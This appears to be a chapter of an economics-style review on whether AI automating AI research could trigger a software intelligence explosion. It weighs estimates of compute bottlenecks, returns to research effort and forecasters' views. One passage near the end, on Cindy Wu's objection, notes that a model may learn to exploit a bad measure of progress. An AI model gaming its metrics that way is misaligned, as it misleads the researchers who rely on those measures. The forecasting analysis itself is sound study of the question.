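At σ = 0.5, the calculation is the same as for a project that spends half its time waiting for tests, with the weight γ replacing the share of time spent waiting. Pinker's claim about pace therefore amounts to saying that σ is about 0.5 or lower. A higher σ allows for researchers who use extra thinking to get by with fewer or smaller tests.

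The evidence so far does little to settle the value of σ. At ten times the labour, the table gives a speed-up of 1.8 if σ is 0.5 and 3.2 if σ is 1, and nobody can measure labour or progress precisely enough to tell these apart with confidence. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is compatible with either. At a thousand times the labour, the speed-ups are much further apart, at 2 and 32.

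### When progress sustains itself

Suppose AI systems can do everything that a human AI researcher does. When A doubles, a developer can run twice as many of them on the same chips, and the extra labour can improve the algorithms again. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of this kind, in which the number of chips and human researchers stays the same. Whitfill and Wu work out when one would happen:

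| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

With φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, the path of progress depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the relevant sum is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If σ is exactly 1, only half of λ counts, so the sum is 0.85 and progress slows down. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches its ceiling, and only a φ above 1 could keep progress accelerating. Each improvement would then have to make the next one so much easier that human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, and the opposite happened with chips.

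When compute is not a limit, the condition φ + λ > 1 is the same as saying that a rate of return,

r = λ/(1 − φ),

is above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought used this measure in a 2025 report. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles once. If r is 2 and researchers never duplicate work, each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before. After a first doubling that took a year, all the later ones together would take less than two and a half years, unless some physical limit stopped them. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last.

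*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates of r. Eth and Davidson put it between 1 and 4. Other researchers' central estimates run from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models, and most of their ranges include 1. These estimates therefore leave it unclear whether an intelligence explosion would happen, even if compute never became a bottleneck.

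### Two answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI developers responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace labour, developers should have bought far more of it per employee. In the formula, when wages double relative to the price of compute, a developer that minimises its costs multiplies its compute per employee by 2^σ. That is a sixfold increase if σ is 2.58, but only 1.4-fold if σ is 0.5.

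They had 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year. They estimated σ once with ordinary research compute as the input, and once with the number of experiments a developer could run near the size of its largest models.

| Data | σ, counting all research compute | σ, counting experiments near the largest size |
|---|---|---|
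| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The formula does not allow a negative σ, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So a thousand times more labour would make research 330 times faster by one method and no faster by the other.

The two methods disagree because the largest models grew so much. If a developer's research compute and the compute needed to train its main models both grow tenfold, the developer can run no more full-sized experiments than before. As computation became cheaper, developers bought so much more of it that their spending on it rose relative to wages, as we would expect if compute were replacing labour. But full-sized experiments became more expensive, and developers' spending on them also rose relative to wages, as we would expect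 if developers could not do without them.

The data are too weak to settle which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they took a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that every developer could always run the same number of full-sized experiments, so the data cannot show what happens when that number changes. They acknowledge that the estimate near zero "could be badly wrong" for this reason. They also had to guess many of the wages and which chips each company was using, and their staff counts include people who do no research.

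The higher estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but σ fell to 0.89 when they calculated the prices differently. Because that is below 1, there is a limit to how much extra labour can speed up research, and a thousand times more labour would make it about 16 times faster instead of 330. All of the estimates also come from years when people did nearly all the thinking. Doubling a developer's staff adds researchers of roughly the same kind, whereas AI systems may become both faster and more able.

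### Replies to the bottleneck objection

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion often use estimates of σ from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. With equal weights, that would limit AI research to about six times its present speed, no matter how many highly capable AI systems worked on it. Other economic estimates imply limits between about 2 and 100. Davidson replies to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

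Some of his replies concern the estimates of σ. Economists usually measure σ when the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, so using their figures for a thousandfold change is a "heroic" extrapolation. Their estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganize around whichever input has become plentiful. A factory might take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI systems might take days or weeks. The estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, not of having better ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster.

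Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic could object that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that more efficient algorithms do not increase their number. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress did not slow over the previous ten years, even though the world's capacity for such experiments fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute.

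This is his best argument, because it uses the industry's own history instead of figures from factories. But it concerns the world's total capacity. An individual developer may have kept up its number of large experiments by spending more, and the history does not show what would have happened without the extra spending. Researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments, as they do with scaling laws, although some methods help only in large networks.

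Davidson finds the low ceilings implausible. He thinks that unlimited, extremely capable researchers would surely speed up progress more than tenfold, by improving every part of the software, stopping bad experiments early and thinking of better ideas. Conversations with AI researchers inform this judgement, but it is the very point that a sceptic disputes. He adds that a developer needs only one low-compute way to improve AI. If large experiments become a bottleneck, the developer can turn to better training data or better tools for existing models. That makes a hard ceiling less likely, provided that these alternatives can be tested with little compute and do not soon run out.

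Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that a bottleneck in this range would matter only late in an explosion. The formula supports this less well than he suggests. With ten times the labour, the two ends of his range give similar speed-ups of 2.8 and 3.2. With a thousand times the labour, they already differ widely, at 10 and 32, and with a hundred thousand times they give 20 and 316. He put the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40%. He defined an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

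In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Davidson returns to the methods that help only in large networks. Their benefit grows as developers buy more chips, even if nobody has another idea, so past progress may overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion.

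Davidson thinks the resulting error is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of their training runs changes little in that time. He is guessing about how they measure it, and asks them to publish the data. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses the related risk that automated researchers who can run only small experiments will overlook something as useful as the transformer.

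### Efficiency and capability

The formula for F treats labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this is implausible for AI research, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of improvement: capability, which is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks.

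An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever more cheaply, but people still have to do the rest, and their work sets the pace. In Tadepalli's model the most that research can speed up is

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−s)),

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and s is the elasticity between tasks. He sets s at 0.61, a value from a model by Epoch AI. If AI did half of the tasks at no cost, research could go at most about six times faster, because people would concentrate on the other half and plentiful results from AI would partly make up for what was still scarce. If s were zero, the limit would be two. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so each task gets less compute.

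Tadepalli compares both kinds of progress with the growth in research staff at leading companies, which was about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency estimate comes mainly from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Combined with figures on training, this gives an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year, so the return on research effort is barely above 1.

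Tadepalli measures AI capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when an AI system has a 50% chance of completing it. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people were needed for half of all research, two doublings would reduce that share to 8%. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more compute.

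| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Return for capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 (an explosion) | – | – | 49% |

To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for each input. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which describes the past. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Knowing its rate of progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs.

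An explosion in this sense need not be fast. With a return of 1.07, each doubling of efficiency takes only about 4% less time than the last, even if no researcher duplicates another's work. Efficiency would have to double about 15 times, or grow roughly 40,000-fold, before the doublings came twice as quickly. A return above 1 implies that progress would eventually run away, but a forecaster also needs to know how far above 1 the return is.

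The estimate for capability assumes that METR's tasks are typical of AI research, although many of them have clear answers, like the tasks in Anthropic's index. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *Could AI slow science?*, expects AI to take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to define but still essential. He points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster. In Tadepalli's terms, he predicts that capability will be the bottleneck. If he is right, the figure of 3.45 is much too high.

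The most important omission in Tadepalli's model is the compute needed for experiments. The model counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers. Tadepalli acknowledges that such experiments are one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, and in his later reply to METR he attributed a large share of Anthropic's acceleration to research compute. His 49% is therefore an estimate of how likely AI is to replace human thinking fast enough if testing does not hold it back. Pinker rejects that assumption in his claim about the pace of progress, so the estimate is not evidence against his claim.

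In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Wu and several co-authors (2026) model a wider range of feedback loops. They multiply the elasticities around each loop. For example, if 1% better AI adds 0.5% to research effort, and each 1% of extra effort makes AI 0.8% better, the loop returns only 0.4% for the original 1%, and the effect dies away. From the data available in September 2026, they calculate that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They also allow for AI that gets better at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting much better at other valuable work.

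### Slower growth in compute

All these models of an explosion estimate what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. The supply has been growing very quickly, and some forecasters expect AI progress to slow when that growth slows. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that better algorithms come only from more experimental compute, and that extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion.

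Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025. Under this assumption, their growth rates must be proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. On those projections, AI systems that complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. Systems with an 80% success rate on such tasks would arrive seven years later than on the old trend, because more of the progress they need would fall in the slow period.

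As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as the theory requires, though the gains flattened somewhat for the largest models. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it does not test the more controversial assumption that labour makes no difference to algorithms.

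Allowing for human researchers changes the forecast very little. If the number of staff keeps growing while the growth rate of compute halves, the growth of time horizons slows by 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could change the forecast much more, because their numbers can grow much faster than a company's staff. Later measurements also pose a problem for the theory. Whitfill and colleagues started from a doubling time of seven months, while Tadepalli's figure for the period since 2023 is 131 days. If the growth of compute did not speed up by a similar amount, something else must have contributed.

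### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) start by comparing the growth of human and AI cognitive labour. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements after pretraining add roughly another factor of three. Together, these make the best models improve as if their training compute were growing more than thirtyfold a year. After including growth in the number of chips that run the models, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans.

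While AI does only a small part of all research, this rapid growth has little effect on the total. Once AI does as much thinking as people do, the total starts to grow at close to AI's rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect larger gains in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

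The argument shows that there could soon be far more thinking, but the speed of progress also depends on how much that thinking can achieve without more experiments. If equipment stays fixed and the weights are equal, a thousand times more labour gives a tenfold speed-up only when σ is about 0.83 or higher. When σ is 0.5, a century's progress would take fifty years. AI could also help build laboratories and equipment, which would raise both inputs, but construction takes time.

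### Why forecasters disagree

Forecasters can avoid choosing a value for σ by estimating the speed of progress directly. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Respondents estimated the probability that progress would triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018. The experts' median estimate was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

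They also asked the forecasters to suppose that AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. So even when told to assume that AI could do the research, most forecasters did not expect progress to triple. That makes sense if they thought research depends on more than researchers. But with so few participants, whose answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, the medians could easily have been different.

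Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) explains why he changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. By 2030 he expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field.

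The main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics. Patel accepts that AI has shown little sign of asking profound new questions, but replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks this skill at solving problems is worth even more in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem holds, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method produces a better model, and would gladly accept a thousand unexplained improvements. If the explanation claim fails anywhere, it will probably fail in AI research, where most of the people paying for the work do not need explanations.

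Patel's comparison works less well for the pace claim. An AI system can write thousands of proofs and use Lean to find the few that work, because checking a proof takes very little computation. Testing a training method at full size may require a large part of a developer's chips, so no developer could test thousands of them that way.

Cindy Wu, responding to the essay, also objected that somebody has to define a good measure of progress before AI can improve on it, and that a model may learn to exploit a bad one. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist, such as pretraining loss. Others could be how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a system that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that methods developed for one purpose often work for others, as with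 the transformer, whose inventors wanted better translation. His answer is reasonable for general learning ability but less convincing for skills such as running a company, where a good result may take years to recognize.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together two people who disagree about how far AI can improve itself without more chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. He thinks there is a more than 50% chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts that chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

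Erdil says the main difference is how much each of them believes in a software-only singularity, another name for a software intelligence explosion. It would require AI systems to get so much better at using a fixed supply of compute and real-world data that the feedback continues through many factors of ten. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. He also co-authored the estimate of 0.83 for chess programs, which is below the level needed for an explosion.

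Erdil's later date is compatible with rapid AI progress. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam video game store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. More chips and data could produce such gains without any explosion. The end of 2027 will therefore test Kokotajlo's forecast better than Erdil's, but not decisively, because Kokotajlo puts the chance of full automation by then only slightly above even.
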